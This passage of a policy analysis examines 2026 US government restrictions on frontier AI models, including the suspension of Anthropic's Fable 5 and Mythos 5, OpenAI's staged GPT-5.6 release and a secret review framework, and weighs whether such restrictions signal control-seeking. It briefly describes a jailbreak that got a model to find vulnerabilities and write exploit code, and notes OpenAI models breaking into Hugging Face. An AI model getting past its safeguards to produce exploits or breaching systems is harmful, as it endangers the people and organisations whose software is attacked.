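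The objection did not last long. On 2 June Anthropic announced access for about 150 more organisations, and President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity the same day. He had pulled an earlier version amid concern that it could hurt American competitiveness, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*.

Under the final text of *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), the NSA's director uses a classified test to decide which models are capable enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government such a model up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and may work with officials to choose those partners. The arrangement is voluntary, and one clause specifies that nothing in it authorises mandatory licensing. The order also directs agencies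 to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate.

The government also wanted to use these models more itself. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a memorandum of 5 June in which Trump told the security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their own staff.

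### Eighteen days without Fable and Mythos

On Friday 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to the company that it would need a licence before giving either model to any foreign national anywhere in the world, and would face criminal and civil penalties for doing so without one. *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (News Times, 2026) reports that the requirement would last "until further notice". Lutnick explained how to apply for a licence but gave no reason for requiring one, beyond citing laws on civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence.

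The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, officials had described only one jailbreak, and only orally. The jailbreak amounted to asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws.

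The warning came from researchers at Amazon. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers' method got Fable to identify several vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested could also write the exploit, even its own small Haiku 4.5. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, although it also interrupts harmless coding more often.

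The Commerce Department restored access in two steps. On 26 June it let about 100 US organisations use Mythos 5 again (Engadget, *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models*, 2026). Fortune (2026) quotes Lutnick's letter of approval, in which he credited Anthropic with "significant progress" on the risks. On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models.

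The government attached conditions to ending the ban. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, reporting for Reuters, saw a letter in which Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or if Anthropic broke its commitments. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models, dedicated staff and significant computing power for testing and research.

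### OpenAI's turn

While Anthropic was still negotiating, the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. A source told Axios that officials stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability and they wanted to be sure of the safeguards.

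OpenAI began a limited preview of GPT‑5.6 on 26 June. It said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it had agreed to this because it seemed the surest path to a broad release within weeks. It added that such a process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from defenders and others who need them. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*, the administration would approve customers case by case, and its criteria were unclear.

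Commerce's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), then examined the model, with OpenAI's engineers on hand in Washington. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 7 July that the government had given OpenAI a green light, but a White House official told Axios that "no such permission is required or granted". GPT-5.6 went on general sale on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and the Treasury Secretary, and said that OpenAI had made many changes during the talks.

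### Gold Eagle and the unpublished framework

On 14 July the White House launched Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for software flaws that the June order had called for. According to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026), its stated job is to coordinate finding, confirming and fixing vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure. Three days later CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) cited two people who said the administration had begun to dictate which companies could use the latest models. Quartz, summarising CNBC, wrote that companies would need Washington's approval before bringing partners into a launch through Gold Eagle. The two articles count as one piece of evidence because they rest on the same reporting.

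A White House official again replied that the government does not approve releases and that their timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies". The denial and CNBC's report can both be partly true, because the official was talking about releases and CNBC's sources were talking about early partners. The June order already provides for officials to help choose those partners. The official did not say whether a company can refuse that help.

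The administration completed its framework for reviewing models in early August and showed it to selected companies. Axios' *Scoop* on the contents, based on people whom officials had briefed, gives the fullest account:

- The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks. It has no clear definition of either term.
- It excludes open models, and nothing in it restricts them after release.
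- During a 30-day government review before release, the developer's own employees would have limited access to the model.
- The developer would store the model in a high-security environment and keep detailed logs of who uses it.
- Officials from several agencies would carry out the review, without a single office in charge.

The White House did not plan to publish its AI framework. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reported that companies not invited to the briefings still did not know what it contained, and that nobody could say who would count as a trusted partner or whether an allied government could. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the text was still not public, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, reported the same in mid-October.

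In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the White House had recently asked officials at the Commerce Department's testing centre, by then renamed CAISSI, to report informally to a White House office.

### The government's case at full strength

Before any official acted, the UK institute's tests of Mythos Preview had shown that the danger was real, and Anthropic itself had stressed it. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the security researcher Peter Girnus, who said that a company that describes its product as a munition in every press release will eventually find a government that believes it. On 12 June, Anthropic was offering that product to hundreds of millions of people, and another large technology company had just reported a way around the safeguards.

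Nobody outside Anthropic could have known that Friday how serious the problem was. Suppose an 18-day suspension does 20 units of harm through lost business and lost defensive work, and a universal jailbreak in criminal hands would do 1,000. Suspending the model is then worthwhile if the chance that the report points to such a jailbreak is above 2%. Anthropic's engineers, who had studied the technique, would have put the chance far below that, but an official who had heard one alarming account might sincerely have put it higher. An attacker who had found and stored new flaws would also keep them after Anthropic closed the hole, whereas customers would get Fable back.

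The ban's odd form also has an innocent explanation. Congress had not given anyone the power to recall an AI model. Export controls already existed and took effect at once, but they apply to foreigners and foreign destinations. A secretary who wanted a quick halt would have had to aim it at foreigners, even if the worry was about hackers in general.

With GPT-5.6, the government had better evidence and took a milder step. OpenAI's own figures showed that the model was competitive with Mythos Preview at exploiting software flaws while producing about a third as much text. Officials asked for a delay before the launch, so no customer lost a service. They used the delay to run tests, and OpenAI made changes as a result. Later that month, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, which makes two weeks of extra checks on models of this class look fairly modest.

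There is also a good argument for keeping part of the framework secret. If the threshold for hacking ability were published, a hostile state could learn what American agencies know how to detect, and a developer could train a model to score just below the threshold. The argument is much weaker for the rules on who may become a partner, because telling a hospital that it needs a security team and a record of maintaining critical systems would not help a spy.

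### What the critics accept and what they reject

The most detailed criticism comes from the Center for American Progress, a centre-left think tank. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* accepts that the government may need to act against a dangerous model, and that the directive on Mythos may have been legitimate, or one that another administration would also have issued. It objects that the directive, the request to OpenAI and the secret framework together amount to a licensing system that no law authorises. It also doubts that OpenAI agreed to its limits voluntarily, because the company did so two weeks after seeing what had happened to Anthropic.

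The think tank's main fear is that, without public rules for the partner list, the White House could name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner and exclude the Democratic National Committee shortly before an election, and nobody outside would know. The White House could also approve one company's model and hold back a competitor's. Both examples are hypothetical, and the think tank presents no evidence that either has happened. They show how a government could gain power by controlling who gets early access, without keeping any model for itself.

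A right-leaning policy group reached a similar view through a different argument. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (26 June 2026) calls the result an involuntary licensing system in which nobody knows the requirements. It argues that even the administration does not seem to know what safeguards it would accept. If so, that counts slightly against control-seeking, because a government planning to keep the best models for itself would probably know what it wanted from their developers, while one that was improvising might not. But a later official could also easily abuse a system with no fixed standard.

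Developers outside the briefings have a more practical complaint. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, points out that only the big companies have read the rules, and that the White House largely left open-source developers out of the preview. A coalition from the left and the right has asked for the rules to be published. The framework exempts open models, so the secrecy hurts their developers less than it hurts a smaller company building a closed model, which cannot tell whether its next model will be covered. Partner status is also valuable. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* called membership possibly one of the hottest tickets in corporate America.

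Just Security argued that the administration could not lawfully create a mandatory permit without statutory backing, and that courts would quickly block an attempt to do so. This protects companies more from a formal licence than from an informal request, because a company that agrees to wait has no government refusal to challenge in court, even if it agreed only because it feared an export ban.

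*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, compares the American order with the EU's approach. The EU's AI Office can also demand access to models and test them, but it does so under published articles of the AI Act, whereas the American order relies on a classified threshold. Government access to models before release is therefore not suspicious in itself, and a government can have it without this much secrecy, although the NSA's director has more secrets to protect than a regulator like the AI Office.

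### The Pentagon dispute as evidence of motive

People who suspect the government's motives usually start with its earlier quarrel with Anthropic. The Pentagon wanted the right to use AI models "for any lawful purpose". Anthropic wanted to exclude autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, and talks broke down. In February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's models, and in March the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label it normally reserves for foreign adversaries. Anthropic sued. In late April the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, told Congress that an "ideological lunatic" ran the company.

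This history makes a hostile motive for the June directive more plausible. Dean Ball, an AI policy expert who had served briefly in the administration, wrote in a post quoted by Kahn that it was impossible to tell whether the directive was a legal attack on Anthropic or extreme hawkishness on national security. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* made the same point about whether the motive was safety or dislike of the company.

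But an official can be hostile to a company without seeking control. An official who wants to punish a company gains nothing from exclusive use of its model, and may be happy for nobody to have it. If hostility explains why the directive was so broad, there is less reason to infer control-seeking, much as there was when commercial interest explained many of the companies' restrictions. The subject of the quarrel is more relevant than the insults. The Pentagon wanted to use a powerful model without its developer's limits, and mass surveillance is one of the uses that could help a government entrench itself. Still, a government might reasonably object to any supplier that tells it how to use what it buys.

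Three facts limit what we can conclude from the dispute. By April, the White House was at odds with the Pentagon and was looking for a way to bring Anthropic's models back into government. The NSA kept using Mythos throughout the dispute. OpenAI, which had signed a contract with the Pentagon, also faced limits on its next model. OpenAI received a request, whereas Anthropic had received an order with criminal penalties, but GPT-5.6 was not yet on sale, so a request was enough. The difference in treatment is probably weaker evidence of hostility than it first appears.

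### Against the baseline

The four interventions depart from the baseline by very different amounts.

Only part of the April objection was about safety. Outsiders had got into Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it, so an official could sincerely have wanted to keep the group with access small. The other part, the worry about computing power, had nothing to do with danger. It is the clearest reported case of officials preferring their own access to other people's, although the press heard about it from an anonymous official and Anthropic denied the shortage. Large customers often want priority, which is less than exclusive use. The government also either failed to stop the expansion or stopped trying.

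The June directive was a poor fit for its stated hazard. It left an American criminal free to use Fable, at least on paper, but barred a British hospital and some of the engineers who maintained the safeguards. The Commerce Department could have given Anthropic a few days to block the technique, and the new classifier shows that something like this was feasible. It could also have limited the ban to China, Russia and similar countries, though users can disguise their location online. GPT-5.5, which Anthropic says could find the same flaws, stayed on sale. Fear and haste could explain all of these mistakes, and the department corrected them in under three weeks.

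The limits on GPT-5.6 closely resemble a sincere staged release. Officials named a capability, tested for it, obtained changes and then allowed the model's release. Only the choice of partners differs much from a sincere staged release, because nobody outside knew the selection criteria.

Together, the partner approvals that CNBC reported and the framework depart further from the baseline than that, and they have lasted longer. Officials may be well placed to vet applicants, and they help do so for the top tier of Anthropic's security programme. But a sincere government would have little reason to hide the standards an applicant must meet.

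Set against the nine procedural features, the record looks like this:

| Feature | June directive | Partner approval and framework |
|---|---|---|
| Stated hazard, with evidence | None in the letter; one jailbreak described orally | Hacking ability named; threshold classified |
| Published criteria | None | None |
| Like treatment | GPT-5.5 stayed on sale, but OpenAI's next model also faced limits | Outsiders cannot check |
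| Least restrictive measure | No; covered every foreign national worldwide | Fairly mild if truly voluntary |
| End date or condition | None at first, but over in 18 days | Review lasts up to 30 days |
| Reasons and an appeal | A licence procedure, but no reasons | None known |
| Records open to inspection | Some letters reached the press | Access logs; no known outside inspection |
| Outside review | Tests by the Commerce Department's own centre | No independent reviewer known |
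| Limits on insiders | No known limits on officials' use | Limits on developers' staff; rules for officials unclear |

The quick reversal is the best evidence in the government's favour. On 12 June it had Mythos off the market, with a legal tool to keep it off and no deadline for letting it back. A government that wanted Mythos for itself would probably have kept that position, but this one gave it up. The evidence would be stronger if the government had received nothing in return. It kept the power to reimpose the ban, and Anthropic promised it earlier access to future models. An official who cared more about lasting influence than about these two models might have accepted that exchange.

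The exemption for open models is also evidence against control-seeking, because anyone can run a published model without being on a partner list. A government seeking control should want to close that route first. However, such a government would give up little by exempting open models while they remain behind the frontier, and the White House had reportedly considered banning Chinese ones in July. The order's provision for rural hospitals and local utilities is weaker evidence against control-seeking, since these are defenders with no obvious political use. Anthropic has also started selling a newer model to the public since August, so the framework has not kept ordinary customers from using frontier models.

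The limits on developers' staff are harder to score. They would make it harder for a company's executives to secretly exploit a dangerous model during the review, the kind of protection Forethought recommends. But the government is restricting access here, so the matching test is whether its own officials face limits. The June order calls for insider-risk and use conditions on the government's access but doesn't specify them. For up to 30 days, some officials might be freer to use a new model than most of the people who built it. The reported limits are therefore reassuring about companies but provide little evidence about the government.

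The two rows on tests and records depend on who does the checking. According to Anthropic, CAISI told the company that its safeguards were extraordinarily strong, even though the Commerce Department had just banned the model. That suggests CAISI's researchers could reach an inconvenient conclusion. If their successors now report to a White House office, even informally, such conclusions may be harder to reach or publish.

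### Disclosure, courts and Congress

The Center for American Progress wants Congress to give the president a clear but temporary power to restrict a model, subject to disclosure, judicial review and possibly a congressional override. It wants these safeguards to apply whatever legal authority an administration uses. Each remedy would supply something the table shows is missing.

Mandatory *disclosure* would help an observer most. If the White House had to publish its criteria and report which applicants it accepted and refused, outsiders could check whether it treated similar applicants alike. A classified annex could protect the test scores and the threshold. A government that hoped to favour its allies would lose more from this than a sincere one, particularly if the report had to name the applicants.

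*Judicial review* would let a company challenge a restriction before a judge whom the White House cannot dismiss. Judges would need to see classified evidence, and they often defer to the executive on national security. Courts are also slow, and a case about the June directive might have begun only after the ban had ended. Even so, officials who expect to defend a decision in court have a reason to write down a real explanation when they make it. Judicial review would help less with informal requests, unless the law treated official pressure to delay a model as a restriction.

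A *congressional override* would let elected politicians end a restriction that had outlived its purpose. But a president could usually veto the attempt, and Congress would then need a two-thirds vote in both houses to override the veto. A restriction that lapses after a fixed period unless Congress renews it would be a stronger check, because the government would have to win a vote to keep it. However, Congress might let a well-founded restriction lapse through delay or party conflict.

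People who disagree about much else support these proposals. Anthropic said on the day of the ban that government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent statutory process grounded in technical facts. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported in August that members of Congress had begun to complain about an "ad-hoc" strategy. The Center for American Progress describes two bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to deal with some of these issues.

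### Why the missing features cannot simply be added up

Much of what looks bad for the government in the table's right-hand column comes from a single decision not to publish the framework. Without the text, applicants have no criteria to work from, outsiders cannot compare cases, and nobody can tell whether an appeal exists. Counting each gap separately therefore counts the same secrecy several times.

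The size of the error is easy to underestimate. Suppose an observer starts with a 10% probability that a government is control-seeking, or odds of 1 to 9. The observer then sees three signs, each twice as likely from a control-seeking government as from any other: a directive without reasons, an unpublished framework, and a partner list with unknown criteria. These numbers and the results are illustrative, not estimates of any official's motives.

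If the three signs are independent, the observer doubles the odds three times and gets 8 to 9, a 47% probability of control-seeking. If one habit of secrecy produces all three signs, the observer can double the odds only once and gets 2 to 9, or 18%.

A simple model can produce the lower figure. Suppose that 80% of control-seeking governments have a habit of secrecy, and 40% of others do, since security agencies hide things for many reasons. Suppose also that a government with the habit shows all three signs and one without it shows none. The first sign then reveals the habit, which gives a likelihood ratio of 2, and neither the other two signs nor any further secret documents add evidence.

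Reality is probably somewhere between these cases. The unexplained letter came from the Commerce Department in June, while several agencies wrote the framework over the summer, so the two need not have the same cause. If the second and third signs each add a ratio of 1.3 instead of 2, the combined ratio is about 3.4. The starting probability also matters a good deal:

| Probability at the start | One habit of secrecy (ratio 2) | Partly related signs (ratio 3.4) | Independent signs (ratio 8) |
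|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4% | 6% | 14% |
| 10% | 18% | 27% | 47% |
| 25% | 40% | 53% | 73% |

Two people may agree on every event since April and still differ widely on the probability that the government's restrictions signal control-seeking. A critic who remembers the Pentagon dispute and starts at 25% can reach 73% by treating the signs as independent, while a defender who starts at 2% and attributes all the signs to one habit of secrecy ends at 4%.

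Evidence in the government's favour changes the estimate just as easily. If the quick reversal is half as likely from a control-seeking government as from any other, the 47% estimate falls to 31% and the 18% estimate returns to the original 10%. The favourable signs may also be related. The same pressure from customers and allied governments might have produced both the end of the ban and the speedy clearance of GPT-5.6, in which case the clearance is not further evidence of good faith.

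To get further, an observer needs evidence that secrecy alone would not produce. The partner list is the most promising source. If officials had refused a qualified critic and admitted a less qualified ally, and if that too were twice as likely under control-seeking, the probability of control-seeking would rise from 18% to 31%. Equal treatment of companies in and out of favour would lower it. So would rules that limited what officials themselves could do with a model during the 30 days before anyone else had it.

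## Deciding when to act on an uncertain signal

A defender puts the probability that the US government was seeking control at 4%, and a critic puts it at 73%. Better evidence would narrow this gap, but regulators, legislators and journalists may have to decide what to do before they have it. They need to know how much of the uncertainty such evidence could remove and how sure they must be before they act.

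### The limit that imitation sets

Narrowing access will always be a partly unreliable sign of control-seeking, because some control-seekers can make a restriction look exactly like a sincere one. Let *m* be the share of control-seekers who copy every feature an observer can see. A test that uses only those features cannot tell these imitators from sincere developers, so it can catch at most a share of 1 − *m* of control-seekers without also accusing sincere developers who look the same.

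Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that 100 of 2,000 developers are control-seekers and 60 of them copy every feature, so *m* is 60%. Suppose also that 1,520 of the 1,900 sincere developers have every feature. An observer who clears everyone with a full set of features catches at most 40 control-seekers. To catch 70, the observer would have to accuse half of the 60 imitators, and could do that only by also accusing half of the sincere developers with the same features, which adds 760 false accusations.

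Imitation also limits how much a developer can reduce suspicion by showing every feature. Of the 1,580 developers that do, 60 (3.8%) are control-seekers, only a little below the initial 5%. Checking the same features more carefully doesn't lower that share.

### What better records could remove

The limit depends on what observers can see, so new kinds of evidence can change it. Outsiders now see mainly announcements and written criteria, which are easy to copy. If an independent reviewer could read the application files, an imitator would have to actually admit qualified rivals and critics, and some control-seekers would be unwilling to do that. If *m* fell from 60% to 30%, a test could catch as many as 70 of the 100 without accusing any lookalikes.

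Records would also remove some other noise. An access log can show whether executives are exempt from the rules, and independent tests of a model's dangers reduce the guesswork in the baseline.

Even the best records would leave some uncertainty. An opportunist may not yet have decided to seize anything, so there would be no intention to record. A developer that sincerely trusts only itself with the technology would leave a truthful record of its safety reasoning. A patient control-seeker might pass every review until the capability became valuable enough to justify revealing its aim, though a good procedure would limit the harm it could do in the meantime.

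### The threshold for acting

Let *p* be the probability of control-seeking, *F* the cost of a false alarm (acting against a sincere developer) and *M* the cost of a miss (leaving a control-seeker alone). Acting costs (1 − *p*)*F* on average and not acting costs *pM*, so acting is better when

*p > F / (F + M)*

If a miss is 20 times as costly as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/21, or about 4.8%.

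An observer who starts at 5% is above that threshold before any restriction. The restriction then doesn't change the decision, because a warning sign matters only if it can move someone across the threshold. A measure worth taking at the starting probability is worth applying to every frontier developer, without accusing any one of them.

The rule also assumes that acting prevents all of the harm. If it prevents only a share *e*, the threshold becomes *F* / (*F* + *eM*). Different measures then have very different thresholds. In this example a miss costs 1,000 units:

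| Measure | Cost if the developer is sincere | Harm prevented if it is a control-seeker | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for published reasons | 1 | 100 | 1.0% |
| Have an outsider review who got access | 5 | 200 | 2.4% |
| Impose a sanction, such as an order to release the model more widely | 250 | 500 | 33% |

It usually makes sense to ask a developer for its reasons before going further. A request prevents much less harm than the sanction, but far weaker evidence can justify it because it burdens a sincere developer so little. A wrongful order to release a dangerous model, by contrast, could do permanent damage. The request also produces evidence, because a developer that refuses without a good excuse becomes more suspect, and one that answers gives its critics a claim to test.

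People can therefore agree on a measure while disagreeing about the probability. The observer who puts it at 4% and the one who puts it at 73% should both want the White House to publish its criteria for trusted partners. Only the observer at 73% has grounds to support a measure that requires a probability of at least 33%.

### How political forecasts have performed

Researchers who forecast coups and democratic backsliding have the same problem. *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (Goldstone, Bates and colleagues, 2010) presents one of the best-known models, built for a task force funded by the CIA. The team matched each of 117 onsets of instability, which included civil wars and the overthrow of democratic governments, with three stable countries from the same region and year, then looked for differences two years before the onset.

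Four variables were enough to classify just over 80% of cases correctly: regime type, infant mortality, armed conflict in neighbouring states, and state-led discrimination. Partial democracies split into uncompromising factions were at greatest risk.

Goldstone and colleagues also tested the model as an analyst might have used it from the mid-1990s, with only the data available at the time. Each year the analyst would have flagged the riskiest fifth of countries. Counting each country once for every year, the results for 1995 to 2004 were:

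| | Instability followed | Country stayed stable |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | 233 |
| Not flagged | 3 | 992 |

The model detected 86% of the onsets of instability, but 93% of its warnings were false alarms. A warning raised the probability of instability from 1.7% to 7.2%. That is high enough to justify a minor precaution, but far too low for a measure that requires a probability of at least 33%.

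A forecaster who never issued a warning would have been right 98% of the time, compared with 81% for the model. This is why Soltani, Springman and Wibbels (2025) warn in *New Approaches to Forecasting Civil Violence and Geopolitical Crises* that accuracy is misleading for rare events. The harm from each kind of error is a better guide. If a miss did 20 times as much harm as a false alarm, acting on every flag would have caused 233 units of harm and prevented 360. If the action worked only half the time, it would have prevented 180, and ignoring the model would have been better.

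In *The Future is a Moving Target*, Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues (2019) found that the model's predictive power peaked in the decade Goldstone and colleagues had used to test it and was relatively poor afterwards. They concluded that the causes of instability change over time. Signs of control-seeking in AI could go out of date faster. For example, the meaning of holding a model back changed between 2022 and 2026.

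Two later sets of forecasts, both tested on 2010 to 2019, show how much accuracy depends on the event being forecast. Predictive Heuristics' *How are coups measured?* describes Andreas Beger and Michael Ward's coup forecasts. In *V-Forecast*, V-Dem, a research project that rates democracy around the world, predicts whether a country will move towards autocracy within two years. It measures this on a four-step scale from liberal democracy to closed autocracy.

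| Event | How often it occurred | Ranking score (guessing gets 0.5) | Precision score (guessing gets the rate of the event) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coup attempt | 1.2% | 0.81 | 0.047 |
| Move towards autocracy | About 4% | 0.85 | 0.45 |

The ranking score is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random case where the event occurred than to a random case where it didn't. The precision score is roughly the share of warnings that come true, averaged over stricter and looser cut-offs. The two models rank countries about equally well, but nearly all the coup warnings would be false. V-Dem may do better partly because moves towards autocracy are more common and often gradual. It also draws on its own ratings both to make the forecast and to decide whether it came true.

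A good ranking can still be hard to use. According to Good Authority's *Where are coups most likely to occur in 2017?*, another model's estimate of Turkey's coup risk jumped before the failed coup of 2016, but only enough to rank Turkey 26th among 161 countries. A government that monitored only the top 20 would not have been watching Turkey.

Without past cases to learn from, any indicator based on access to AI will probably perform worse than these forecasts, at least at first. Political scientists' practice of checking forecasts of smaller events against what happened is worth copying. Little's *The Accuracy of Expert Forecasts of Negative Democratic Events* did this for 69 possible setbacks to US democracy. Experts gave these events an average probability of 45%, but 22% occurred. Experts with the lowest opinion of US democracy did only slightly better than someone who always answered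 50%.

Little cut the forecasts' average squared error from 0.20 to 0.10 by taking the median expert forecast and correcting for past pessimism. Always answering 50% would give an error of 0.25. Little seems to have fitted the correction to the same 69 events, which would make it look more accurate than it is. But even without the correction, 13 of the 16 events that the median expert put above 75% happened, and only one of the 40 below 50% did.

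Bright Line Watch's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026) reports that 11 of 37 possible signs of democratic erosion listed for 2025 and 2026 had occurred by July. Observers of AI companies could draw up a similar list, which might include a developer tightening its vetting after rivals have caught up, or supporting a ban on harmless open models. By checking which of these events occurred, they could tell within months whose suspicions deserve attention.

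### Whether to count or to judge

Researchers also disagree about how much democratic backsliding there has been. *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (Little and Meng, 2023) began the current debate by separating objective indicators, such as whether the ruling party lost an election, from expert judgments, such as how fair the election was. The expert judgments showed a modest global decline over the previous decade, while the objective indicators showed very little.

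Little and Meng suggested that experts may have become gloomier as news coverage of backsliding increased, or that leaders may have switched to subtler methods that objective indicators miss. The second explanation is the imitation problem again. If it is right, a flat line on the chart could mean that nothing is wrong or that the imitation is working. They thought expert bias probably explained at least some of the gap.

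Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues defended V-Dem's expert ratings in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding*. They argued that apparently objective indicators involve many hidden judgements, and that relying on fewer judgements does not necessarily make an indicator less biased. *Measuring Backsliding with Observables* (2024) used observable facts to predict the existing ratings. It found some backsliding, but later and weaker than some of the ratings had suggested, which put it between the two sides.

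Other studies tested for the bias directly. *Expert Bias and Democratic Erosion* (Bergeron-Boutin, Carey and colleagues) did not find it in surveys about the United States. *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions* (Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on 334 V-Dem experts, 88% of whom thought that democracy had declined worldwide. Half of them answered a question about the global trend before rating their own country's, to test whether thinking about the world made those ratings more pessimistic.

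On a scale from 0 to 1, these experts rated their country's democratic trend at 0.31, compared with 0.35 for the rest. That difference could easily be due to chance, although they became significantly more pessimistic about the quality of local restaurants. The result is fairly reassuring about V-Dem, but the experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect on the democracy ratings.

Someone watching access to AI also has to choose between counts and expert judgement. Counts, such as the number of organisations with access or the share of applicants refused, are easy to check. But a company can improve its numbers without giving up control, and someone still has to decide what counts as access. For example, it is debatable whether a customer who can order a code scan from Mythos but cannot prompt the model has access to it. An expert can take such details into account, but may also judge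 a company more harshly after a month of bad press. It is probably best to use both methods and investigate when they disagree.

Little and Meng, replying to their critics in *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding*, complained that alarming claims about democracy rest on weaker evidence than political scientists usually require. The usual standard of evidence is fair for the claim that a company is seeking control, but too high for deciding to ask the company for its reasons, which may be worthwhile even if the probability that it is seeking control is 1%.

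### What each error costs

A false alarm also affects developers that nobody accused. If they see caution punished, some will release dangerous models sooner, and others will choose safeguards for their appearance rather than their effectiveness.

False alarms also make people pay less attention to later warnings. Goldstone and colleagues' model gave 13 false alarms for every correct warning. If each false alarm made the public 5% less likely to respond to the next warning, 13 of them would cut the chance of a response by about half.

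A miss could be far worse, since people who already hold a decisive capability may be able to prevent any correction. But narrowing access comes early in the route to a coup that Forethought describes, so a miss then need not be final. If later signs would reveal half of control-seekers in time, the expected harm from a miss now is halved, and the 4.8% threshold rises to 9.1%. Faster AI progress would make this less reassuring, because the later signs might appear only weeks before it was too late.

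The factor of 20 is an assumption, and anyone can lower the threshold towards zero by imagining a worse catastrophe. A government could use that reasoning to justify taking over every frontier developer, which would create the exclusive control that the warning was meant to prevent. An estimate of the harm from a false alarm has to include the chance that whoever imposes the sanction is the one seeking control.

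### Three ways to respond

One response is to stop treating restricted access as an indicator of control-seeking. This is nearly right for very dangerous models, because restrictions on them reveal almost nothing about motive. It would also spare careful developers from defending every decision.

However, the same rule would ignore the sign even when it is informative, such as when the model is harmless or the restriction mainly stops competitors. Control-seekers would also learn that they could restrict access without attracting scrutiny. The political forecasts suggest that a warning can be useful even if it is wrong nine times out of ten, as long as reacting to it takes little effort and does little harm.

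Observers could instead act only when a second sign appears, such as unrecorded use by executives or an exception for an ally. Suppose each of two independent signs appears in 80% of control-seekers and 20% of the 1,900 sincere developers. Waiting for both signs cuts the number of sincere developers under suspicion from 380 to 76, but it also lowers the share of control-seekers caught from 80% to 64%.

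A second sign adds little evidence if the same habit of secrecy produced both. The more conclusive signs also tend to come later, so an observer who waits for two may give up the early warning that made access worth watching. Waiting for two signs is therefore better suited to sanctions, where a mistake does more harm, than to requests for information.

The remaining option is to mandate procedures that make every restriction easier to judge. Lawmakers could require any developer or agency that restricts a frontier model to publish its reasons and criteria, set a date for renewal, and let an outsider compare how it treated similar applicants. These duties place little burden on a sincere developer, so they are worth imposing at the starting probability of control-seeking, without accusing anyone. They would also supply the second signs that the previous approach depends on.

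The best objection is that good procedures can make exclusive control more secure. Little and Meng point out in their reply that autocracies with parties, legislatures and courts look more democratic than one-man dictatorships but also last longer. A developer with published criteria and a respected review board might likewise keep a capability to itself for years because its critics had relaxed.

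That risk is serious when the features are easy to copy, and a law that required only published criteria might do more harm than good. The risk is smaller when a reviewer can order wider release, but the reviewer could make a dangerous mistake or answer to a government with ambitions of its own. It would be safer to allow court appeals of the reviewer's orders and to let a developer keep an urgent restriction in place until the court rules.
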